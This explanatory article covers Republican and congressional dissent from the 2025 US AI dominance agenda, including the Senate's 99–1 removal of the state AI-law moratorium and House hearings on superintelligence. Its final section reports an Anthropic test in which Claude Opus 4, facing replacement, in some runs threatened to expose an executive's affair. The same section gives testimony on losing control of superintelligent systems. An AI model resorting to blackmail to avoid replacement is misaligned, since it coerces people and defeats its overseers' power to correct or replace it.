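# Republican and congressional dissent from the US AI dominance agenda in 2025

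## What was the AI dominance agenda, and who stood behind it?

In 2025 President Donald Trump's second administration adopted the AI dominance agenda, a policy of developing artificial intelligence (AI) fast, regulating it lightly and staying ahead of China. Trump set the goal by executive order in his first week back in office, Vice President JD Vance defended it in Paris in February, and the White House published a detailed plan in July. The agenda's strongest supporters were technology investors and executives, some of whom had joined the government. Other parts of Trump's coalition were much less keen, and during 2025 Republican senators, governors and activists publicly opposed pieces of the agenda. Their reasons often had little in common, and only some of these critics feared that AI could cause a catastrophe.

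### The order, the speech and the plan

Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) on 23 January 2025, making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He had already revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's October 2023 order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI, so the new order dealt with what remained of Biden's policy. The word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of Biden's order. Trump told his science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. The same advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

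Vance presented the policy abroad on 11 February, at a Paris summit that had grown out of an earlier conference on AI safety. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that the government would avoid excessive regulation, that AI would stay free of "ideological bias", and that its growth would be good for workers.

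Vance made two arguments against regulation in the speech. The first was that heavy rules could kill an industry that was only just taking off. The second was that the people who ask most loudly for safety rules are very often those who already lead the market, so politicians should ask whether such rules serve the public or the company requesting them. He added that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He approved of stopping a predator from reaching a child online, but distinguished that from stopping an adult from reading an opinion. He also said that AI "will never replace human beings". Critics in his own party would press him on these commitments on children and jobs.

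More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Conservatives outside the technology industry liked parts of the speech. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) praised it the next day as closer to American values than anything Big Tech offered.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* followed on 23 July. It has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The first covers deregulation, freely downloadable models, wider use of AI in government and retraining for workers. The second includes faster permits for data centres and chip factories and a larger electricity grid, since American generating capacity had stagnated while China's grid grew quickly. The third involves selling American chips, models and software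 to allies while keeping advanced chips from adversaries. The plan contains more than 90 federal actions, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, three executive orders accompanied the plan, covering data-centre permits, AI exports and what Trump called "woke AI" in government.

Most of the later fighting concerned a few sentences in the plan about state law. Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt by passing a statute, but three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from the year's budget bill. The plan relied on federal funding instead. Agencies that award AI-related funds would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective,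 according to AGORA's archived copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfered with its own duties. In the same passage, the White House promised not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws", but it gave no test for distinguishing these from burdensome ones.

The plan paid more attention to the risks of AI than the Paris speech might suggest. The White House wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones, "are poorly understood", and proposed a military research programme on how to understand and control them. It warned that these systems could soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the making of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would work with developers to test for these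 dangers. The plan went further on biology, proposing an enforced requirement that research institutions receiving federal money buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers.

That duty falls on laboratories, however, and the plan puts no comparable duty on AI developers. They may cooperate with CAISI's tests, but nothing obliges them to submit a model or to hold back one that does badly. The testing had support among Republicans in Congress. In a statement published by the House Science Committee for a January 2026 hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte of California praised CAISI's work and announced legislation to make the center permanent.

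### Sacks against the "doomers"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host who served as Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, was the official who argued hardest against warnings of catastrophe. His case depends on a few terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop such a system. Catastrophic risk covers any mass harm from AI, including loss of control and weapons of mass destruction built with AI's help. "Doomer" is an unfriendly name for someone who takes these possibilities seriously.

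Sacks wrote on X on 9 August that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) covered the post the next day, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced it in full. Sacks was attacking the forecast of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, pulls away from every competitor and soon becomes a "godlike superintelligence". He reasoned that if this were happening, the gap between the best model and the rest should be widening. Instead, he saw models with similar benchmark scores, companies overtaking one another with each release, and different models getting good at different things. He added that models still could not set their own goals and needed people to prompt them and check their output, so predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".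 He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power used for censorship, and said that competition among five American companies made that harder. He conceded that the situation could change.

This argument is reasonable against one story but much weaker against the others. Five companies with similar models could each build a system that they cannot control, and someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Barely two weeks earlier, the White House had listed AI-assisted weapons as a near-term risk in a plan that Sacks's office had helped to prepare. On jobs, Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, countered him with a survey that showed a 140 per cent jump in layoffs in July, nearly half of it linked to AI and "technological updates". One month's figures for such a loosely defined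 category do not settle much either way.

By November Sacks had moved from criticising the doomers' forecasts to criticising their funding. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used over $1 billion to manufacture public distrust of AI. In his account, the money came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and that has paid for much research on AI risk. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had traced the grants, and on polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, replied that leaders "across the political spectrum" saw unprecedented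 risks in AI.

Even if the funding is as large as Weiss-Blatt says, it explains American opinion poorly. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about "cheating, bias, job loss" and have little interest in extinction. A billion-dollar campaign about rogue superintelligence should have left the public worried about it. Sacks still held his position, and in January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.

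### The coalition, and two ways of dividing it

Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley began with the support of a few venture capitalists who host a podcast, including Sacks (Goldman, 2025, *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*). They belong to what is often called the tech right, meaning investors, executives and officials who want AI developed fast and with few rules. Marc Andreessen, of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign, and one of the firm's former partners, Sriram Krishnan, became an AI adviser in the White House. The group looked to Trump for light regulation, preemption of state laws, and power and permits for data centres. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, held more than $100 million, according to an Economist article that Mint carried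 in late 2025.

The populist right distrusts large companies and puts workers, family, religion and nation first. Its loudest voice on AI was Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who wanted the president to protect jobs and bring back manufacturing. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri took up much of the same cause in Congress. Religious and family-policy groups overlapped with the populists but wanted different things, including simply to be heard. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies proposed a government-wide working group on technology and the family, and a council to connect religious Americans with Trump's science adviser.

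China hawks accepted the AI race with China but objected to how Trump was running it. They wanted to keep advanced American chips out of China, while the administration was prepared to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell there. They complained that the White House was giving away the dominance it sought.

Two conservative publications divided the right's factions on AI differently in 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, an article for The Daily Signal, describes four coalitions: tech accelerationist, populist, pro-family and national security. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published after Sacks had left his post, describes three camps. Its "Skeptics" combine the populists with the religious conservatives, and its techno-optimists correspond to Mitchell's accelerationists. The third camp, a business-minded middle, has no counterpart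 in Mitchell's article. The magazine places "the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans" there, and says that they like growth and dislike regulation, but that most have thought little about AI and usually side with the optimists. The China hawks do not get their own camp because the dispute over chip exports cuts across the other divisions. Sacks favours sales to China, while some think-tanks otherwise friendly to AI oppose them.

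Both accounts also treat the tech right as small but influential. Tim Estes, whose company makes AI products for children, told Mitchell that the three other coalitions make up more than 80 per cent of Trump's base. He cited no survey for the figure, and he has a commercial interest in the argument. His claim does not necessarily contradict the magazine's, because his covers voters and the magazine's covers politicians. If both are roughly right, Republican officeholders are much closer to the AI industry than their voters are.

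The three-camp account is the better guide to votes in Congress because it includes the undecided members who make up majorities. Mitchell's four-coalition account is more useful for understanding why people object. Neither includes a faction organised around catastrophic risk. Brad Littlejohn, an adviser to a socially conservative AI policy group, came fairly close to that concern when he told The American Conservative that even AI's builders "can't tell us where this is going", but he immediately turned to the harm already reaching children, workers and communities.

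### Four grounds of dissent

Most Republican objections in 2025 rested on one or more of four grounds. Some Republicans wanted states to keep the power to write their own AI laws, whatever those laws contained. Some wanted to protect children and consumers from products already on sale, such as chatbots that draw teenagers into sexual or suicidal conversations. Some worried about jobs, and some about catastrophic risk.

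A politician can defend state laws or worry about jobs without believing that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told The Economist that she broadly supports experiments with AI but draws the line at "beta testing on our children". Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, warned of mass unemployment among working-class Americans. Some people have several of these concerns. Bannon talks about jobs constantly, and he has also said that AI "must be stopped, slowed down and put in the control of humans".

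The grounds for dissent are also worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Dropping preemption would satisfy defenders of state authority but would not make a dangerous model any safer. A strict national law on chatbots and children could satisfy family groups while overriding the states. Retraining programmes address the worry about jobs, at least on paper. People who fear loss of control need the government to be able to test and stop the most powerful systems, and they might well prefer one strict federal law to fifty state laws. The White House could therefore win over some of its critics with small concessions, without conceding anything on catastrophic risk.

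A few objections don't fit well into any of the four. Hawley attacks "transhumanism", the idea that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds, and Bannon predicts a "techno-feudalism" in which ordinary Americans become digital serfs. Both objections concern human purpose and who will hold power. Suspicion of the industry itself underlies many of the others. Hodges, who had welcomed the Paris speech in February, told The Economist by the end of the year that after several decades of experience with technology companies "the trust reservoir is depleted".

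Sacks complained of 1,000 state AI bills and treated them as products of the "doomer-industrial complex", though plenty of state legislation had nothing to do with doom. In Texas, for example, Paxton contributed a ban on using AI to make sexual content featuring children.

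## Why did the Senate vote 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws?

The ban already lacked the votes to survive when the Senate voted on it shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. The Democrats' 47 votes and four Republican votes were enough to remove it from the budget bill, and at least seven Republicans opposed it. Its remaining supporters therefore had little reason to go on record in its favor. Even Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had written the Senate's version, voted to remove it. Republican opponents mostly objected that the ban would take power from the states and leave children, artists and consumers without protection, and hardly any mentioned catastrophic risk.

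### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

In 2024 the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a ten-year pause on state AI laws, according to Nguyen's Verge account, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. In May 2025 House Republicans wrote such a pause, which became known as the moratorium, into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper.

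The ban would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them. The Senate Commerce Committee thought it unlikely that many states would pass such laws, according to its *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The exemptions mostly helped the industry. States could keep rules that "remove legal impediments" to AI or speed up its adoption, according to The Register's *Trump's budget bill would kill state-level AI regulations*. The ban was broad because it also covered "automated decision systems", which included software used in hiring, housing and government benefits. The Markup (2025) reported that Stanford researchers had counted 131 AI laws in 43 states since 2016, and that California alone had 20 in force and 30 more before its legislature.

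Supporters argued that companies could not sensibly follow fifty sets of rules, and that Congress could use the ten years to write a single national law. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025). But the clause did not require Congress to write that law. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that stopping the states while Washington did nothing amounted to choosing innovation "over everything else".

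The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the text on 14 May by 29 votes to 24, along party lines, and the House passed the whole bill on 22 May, according to the National Law Review. The House vote was 215 to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. At least two Republicans who voted for the bill were unaware of provisions in it, according to a press report that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted. Mike Flood of Nebraska had missed a clause limiting judges' power to punish contempt of court, and Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had missed the moratorium.

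Greene admitted this on X on 3 June. She wrote that the clause was on pages 278 and 279 and that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to it as a violation of states' rights. She promised to vote no if the Senate sent the bill back with the clause in it. Since the bill had passed by one vote, her vote alone could have defeated it. According to The Hill's *Greene says she'll vote no on 'big, beautiful bill'*, she repeated the threat at a House hearing on AI that Thursday and said that nobody she knew of in either party had brought the clause up while the bill was going through the House. Caldwell (2025) reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Speaker Mike Johnson considered the moratorium vital to national security and suggested that it would stay.

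The Senate's rules were a bigger obstacle than Greene. Most legislation needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, but Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. The Byrd rule bars provisions from such a bill if they have no real bearing on the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on what is allowed. A flat ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money, and even Moreno had doubted that it could survive.

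Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. Under the text he released on 5 June, a state that wanted money from BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme, could not enforce its AI laws for ten years. The bill added $500 million to the programme for AI infrastructure. For three weeks, senators argued over whether a state that enforced its AI laws would risk losing access to that $500 million or to the roughly $42 billion already in BEAD.

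The parliamentarian decided on 21 June that the provision did not break the Byrd rule, according to CFO Dive. Cruz was by then calling it a "temporary pause". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put the full $42 billion at risk, and the parliamentarian reviewed it again. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reported that she ruled on 27 June that the provision could stay only if its conditions applied solely to the $500 million.

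That ruling left Cruz with a much weaker measure than the House had passed. A state could keep all its AI laws by giving up its share of the new fund, which would be $10 million if the $500 million were split evenly among the fifty states. Yet the rewrite also made the politics harder for Cruz, because rural states with Republican senators were counting on BEAD, and advocacy groups spent June warning them that they could lose it. Axios (2025) concluded in its account of the defeat that the link to broadband "backfired".

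### Seventeen governors and a very mixed crowd

On the day of that ruling, 17 Republican governors asked Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Speaker Johnson to drop the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the letter. The other signatories were from six Southern states (Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Tennessee), five Midwestern states (Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska and the two Dakotas) and five Western states (Alaska, Idaho, Montana, Utah and Wyoming). They included the governors of Thune's and Johnson's home states, South Dakota and Louisiana.

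The governors wrote that they supported the budget bill and "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance", but not a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". They argued that states had shown they could protect consumers and encourage the industry at the same time. Their objection was about who should regulate AI, and they did not claim that Washington was underestimating the technology.

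State attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. Cantwell put their number at 40 in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, while Nguyen counted 37. Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti, who had joined Cantwell and Senator Marsha Blackburn at an online discussion of the moratorium in mid-June, saw the states as a check on "what may well be the most powerful corporations in human history" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025).

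More than 260 state legislators, from both parties and all fifty states, had written to Congress before Cruz published his text. StateScoop reported that they wanted to keep protecting residents from deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job displacement. Theirs was one of the few letters to mention jobs. The governing committee of the National Conference of State Legislatures, under a president who was also a leader of Utah's state senate, restated its opposition in a press release (NCSL, 2025).

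Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator with misgivings about "beta testing" on children, also objected to the timing. Texas legislators meet every two years and had just finished a session in which they passed a set of AI laws. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the moratorium would undo those laws and that legislators could not respond until the next session. She called it "federal overreach" but insisted she wanted Texas to keep its light touch on regulation.

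Child-safety groups and the creative industries also opposed the ban. Encode AI (2025), a youth-led advocacy group, organised a letter in which more than 140 organisations protested that Congress was wiping out state laws without replacing them with federal protections. Parents whose children had died after harm online also wrote to senators, fearing that AI companies would get "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to stop generative AI from copying people's likenesses, and Blackburn spoke repeatedly for the state's musicians. The Writers Guild of America East asked its supporters to call their senators.

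Unions, civil-rights organisations and churches also opposed the moratorium, including the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. So did the Heritage Foundation, probably the best-known conservative think tank in Washington. Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the Article III Project, a right-wing advocacy group, told Bannon's audience that the moratorium would give Big Tech "the green light to censor conservatives", because Florida and Texas had laws meant to prevent that. Axios (2025) quoted him on 24 June and reported that members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, had also written to ask for the provision's removal.

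Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, identified the weakness of such a coalition: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Davis wanted states to stop platforms from removing conservative posts, and civil-rights groups wanted states to stop algorithms from discriminating. Both could support the same amendment, but it is hard to imagine a federal AI law that would satisfy them both.

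Cruz also had strong backing. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of endorsements, the National Association of Manufacturers warned against a "fifty-state patchwork". Sacks presented the measure as a defence against "AI Doomerism" on the American and European left, a description that hardly fits seventeen Republican governors who said they wanted American AI dominance. Vance was less committed. He said on a podcast that he could "go both ways", because he did not want California's rules to control AI but did want to protect Nashville's country singers.

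### The compromise that lasted a weekend

Blackburn was the most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. The Institute for Family Studies reported that she wrote to Thune on 25 June with Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky, asking him to drop the provision. By the end of the following weekend, she had made a deal with Cruz instead.

The deal cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It exempted state laws that protected children, artists and workers or dealt with identity theft, according to *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), a statement from the consumer group Public Citizen. The group thought the exemptions were largely for show. States Newsroom reported that states could have kept enforcing laws against using someone's voice in music without permission, which directly addressed Blackburn's worry about Tennessee. States that refused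 the pause would still lose access to the $500 million. The text was submitted on 29 June as an amendment in Blackburn's name.

According to Politico reporting cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn also wanted a deal because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance the Kids Online Safety Act. She had long sponsored the bill, which would make online platforms protect minors.

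The amendment ran into trouble over how its exemptions were drafted. On Sunday night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted, and by Monday advocacy groups were passing it to Senate leaders. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collected the objections, including that a state law could lose its exemption if it placed a "disproportionate burden" on AI. Almost any law that makes a chatbot company change its product burdens the company in some way, so the industry could have challenged in court the laws Blackburn thought she had saved.

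Bannon and Davis were lobbying Blackburn at the same time. At 8 a.m. on Monday, Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of his programme, *War Room*, to attack the deal. On air they called the moratorium "AI amnesty" and urged listeners to contact their senators. Davis later claimed that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Off air, Bannon told Blackburn that his audience would support her if she abandoned the deal, and Davis pressed Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. Nguyen's account of the day comes largely from Bannon, Davis, and Republican staff and lobbyists.

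At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced that Blackburn no longer supported the language, and she confirmed it two hours later. In a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let Big Tech continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Around 9 p.m. she filed a new amendment with Cantwell. The operative text in the draft from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn was "Strike section 40012."

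Accounts differ on who changed Blackburn's mind. Republican staff and tech lobbyists gave Nguyen the impression that Bannon and Davis had persuaded her, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on catastrophic risk from AI, largely accepted that account. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her, and both men had good reason to play up their influence. The legal analysis explains her stated reason for leaving the deal better than the phone calls do, though the calls must have made it easier for her to break an agreement with a powerful colleague.

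Blackburn may not have been decisive. Nguyen writes that on Monday morning the moratorium seemed to have the votes, because Republicans could pass it without Hawley and Paul. But The Texas Tribune had already named Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the moratorium's most ardent opponents, and States Newsroom expected Jerry Moran of Kansas to vote against it too. If those four had opposed the compromise and the Democrats had stayed united, the moratorium would have lost 51 to 49 even if Blackburn had stayed on Cruz's side. Beall also told Woolf that at about one in the morning everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there".

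### What the 99 votes measure

Senators were by then well into a "vote-a-rama", a marathon session in which they can force votes on any number of amendments to a budget bill. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Susan Collins of Maine had joined Blackburn, Cantwell and the Democrat Ed Markey in sponsoring the amendment to remove the moratorium. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also added her name, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Lobbyists for the moratorium hoped Trump would endorse the five-year version. Cruz said the president supported it, but Trump made no public statement during the night.

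Cruz withdrew the compromise and proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, in which senators call out aye or no together and the clerk records no names. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead, as Axios (2025) reported. A voice vote would also have removed the moratorium, but there would have been no 99–1 count.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in record vote 363, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep it. He had just announced that he would not seek re-election, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The remark was not about AI, but it fits the vote. A retiring senator could back a doomed measure without electoral risk, while a colleague facing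 voters would have given an opponent material for an advertisement about siding with Big Tech against children.

Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, so with the Democrats united, votes from Blackburn, Hawley and Paul would have produced a tie on the amendment to remove the moratorium. A tied amendment fails unless the vice president votes for it. One more Republican vote would have passed it, and Collins, Murkowski, Johnson and Moran were all possible fourth votes. With a fourth vote, the remaining Republicans could not have saved the moratorium. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* cites The Hill, which quoted Cruz acknowledging that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

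Of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium, seven had publicly opposed it before the roll call. The votes of the other 45 reveal little about their opinions on AI. Cruz, for example, voted for the amendment after fighting for weeks to prevent it. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that he blamed the defeat on China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the Republican governors.

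Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Gross (2025), in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, that the 99–1 vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI is with voters and legislators in both parties. Nguyen treated the 52 Republican votes as a display of the populists' strength. Both are partly right about the fight that came before the roll call. Senators had voted at least 45 times that night, and Blackburn's amendment was the only one that had passed. Republicans were generally holding together against changes to the bill, so it was unusual for even seven of them to break ranks on a measure that the White House's AI advisers wanted.

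Still, Republicans could vote against the moratorium without defying Trump, who had stayed silent, or rejecting preemption. Blackburn objected that Congress had not yet passed "federally preemptive legislation" of its own, so she would have accepted a federal law overriding the states if it protected children and privacy well enough. Axios had found many members who wanted a national standard but disliked a ten-year freeze tied to broadband grants. John Cornyn of Texas worried about how the moratorium would affect his state's new AI law, but he was also reluctant to see Congress regulate AI because he doubted that it could keep up.

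### The objectors' reasons

Before the roll call, the Republicans below had objected to the moratorium or joined the effort to remove it. Bill Hagerty of Tennessee is listed because Vance said that Hagerty and Blackburn both wanted to protect Nashville's artists.

| Republican | Position before the vote | Main ground | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Marsha Blackburn | States must protect children and artists until Congress acts | Children and consumers | Axios |
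| Sen. Josh Hawley | People should control their own data and creative work | Children and consumers | The Texas Tribune, NOTUS |
| Sen. Rand Paul | Washington should not tell states what to do | State authority | Privacy Daily |
| Sen. Ron Johnson | Opposed | Not stated | The Texas Tribune |
| Sen. Jerry Moran | Expected to vote against | Not stated | States Newsroom |
| Sen. Susan Collins | Sponsored the amendment | Not stated | Route Fifty |
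| Sen. Lisa Murkowski | Co-sponsored the amendment | Not stated | Congressional Record |
| Sen. John Cornyn | Concerned about Texas's new AI law | State authority | The Texas Tribune |
| Sen. Bill Hagerty | Wanted to protect country artists | Children and consumers | Axios |
| Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene | Would vote no; nobody knows what AI will be capable of | State authority, with a hint of catastrophic risk | Washington Examiner |
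| 17 governors | States must keep the power to protect citizens | State authority | Axios |
| State Sen. Angela Paxton | Texas could not enforce its child-protection laws | Children and consumers | The Texas Tribune |

The two main grounds overlap a lot, since most people who defended state power wanted states to use it for something. Paul comes closest to arguing from state authority alone. He told Privacy Daily that, whatever the issue, he was "not much on the federal government telling the states what to do" (*Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, 2025). Hawley argued almost the opposite way, from individual rights. He asked NOTUS whether people did not have a right to protect their personal information, and artists their songs and writing, and he wanted the law to give them more such rights in the age of AI.

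Republican officeholders barely mentioned jobs. The state legislators had raised job displacement, and Cochrane (2025) defended workers to Fox News readers in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*. But none of the senators' stated objections listed in the table concerns employment.

None of the senators' stated objections is about catastrophic risk either. Greene came nearest to raising it. According to the Washington Examiner, she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be able to do within a decade, and that tying the states' hands was therefore "potentially dangerous". She added that even the experts admitted as much. People who fear loss of control often start from the same uncertainty about future systems, but she did not describe a catastrophe, and she wanted to reduce federal power and preserve that of the states.

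Two weeks before the vote, Salon (2025) reported that Bannon had called AI's leading figures "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". On the moratorium itself, he sounded much more like an old-fashioned opponent of monopoly. He told Nguyen that he was not against AI, only against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people".

The most direct appeal to catastrophic risk came from outside Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit led by the conservative campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, prepared advertisements for Fox News streaming and Newsmax about AI that surpassed humans and went "rogue". The advertisements were meant to remind viewers that conservative politicians, including Cruz, had given the same warning. Yet when Steinhauser spoke to The Texas Tribune about the moratorium, he argued that states could serve as laboratories for future federal law. Americans for Responsible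 Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safeguards, lobbied on states' rights and consumer protection. These groups needed four Republican votes, and state authority and child safety were the arguments most likely to win them. Nothing senators said about the moratorium that June shows that they had larger fears about AI, though some may have had fears they did not need to mention.

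## What did Congress ask about superintelligence in 2025?

Six days before the Senate removed the moratorium, fourteen members of a House committee on China questioned witnesses. Two Republicans and two Democrats asked whether people could lose control of AI, a third Democrat treated superintelligence as the prize in an arms race, and five Republicans asked only about competing with China. At hearings in September, three more House Republicans brought up AI that improves itself. Some of these Republicans were clearly worried, but none proposed giving the government power to stop an American company.

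### Beall's two races

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party, held a hearing on 25 June called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records that the chairman, Republican John Moolenaar of Michigan, opened by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. He had already introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips so that fewer reached China.

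Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told members that the United States was in two races with China. One was for commercial dominance, the kind of contest for economic, military and diplomatic advantage that great powers have always fought. The other was the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He said Nobel laureates and leading computer scientists feared that people might lose control of very advanced systems. The world could face a crisis, he said, if any nation developed superintelligence now, particularly a hostile one. He warned that without guardrails such systems could destroy electricity grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world.

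Beall's distinction matters because a country could win the commercial race and still build a system it cannot control. An American superintelligence might then be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one, and building it sooner would only make the danger arrive earlier.

Beall's policy had three parts, which he called protect, promote and prepare. "Protect" meant keeping American technology away from the Chinese military, and he cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in the previous year. "Promote" meant deregulation, exports and faster adoption by the armed forces. Both would have fitted easily into the plan the White House published a month later. "Prepare" went further and included a classified government programme to measure the risks of loss of control and of weapons use, and a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

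His written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, was blunter. He wrote that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived", compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, and said that a treaty might be needed. In his spoken remarks, he left out the sentence about the race and the word "treaty", and said "a crisis" where he had written "existential crisis". Members who had not read the statement therefore heard a version that was easier to reconcile with a policy of winning the race.

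Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also raised both concerns. He said that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was not enough and "we have to get safety right". He used "powerful AI" to mean something like "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he thought companies could build by late 2026 or early 2027.

Clark's main evidence of danger was an experiment on Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4. Researchers made it an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails. These implied that the company would soon replace it with another system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had yet seen this in the real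 world.

Clark then told members, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." The experiment hardly supports that contrast, since the model that resorted to blackmail was American. He had a stronger case when he said that American companies publish such results and that outsiders would be less likely to learn of them from Chinese companies. He made three requests, two of which would also help Anthropic's business: stricter controls on chip exports, more federal testing through CAISI, and quicker use of AI by government agencies.

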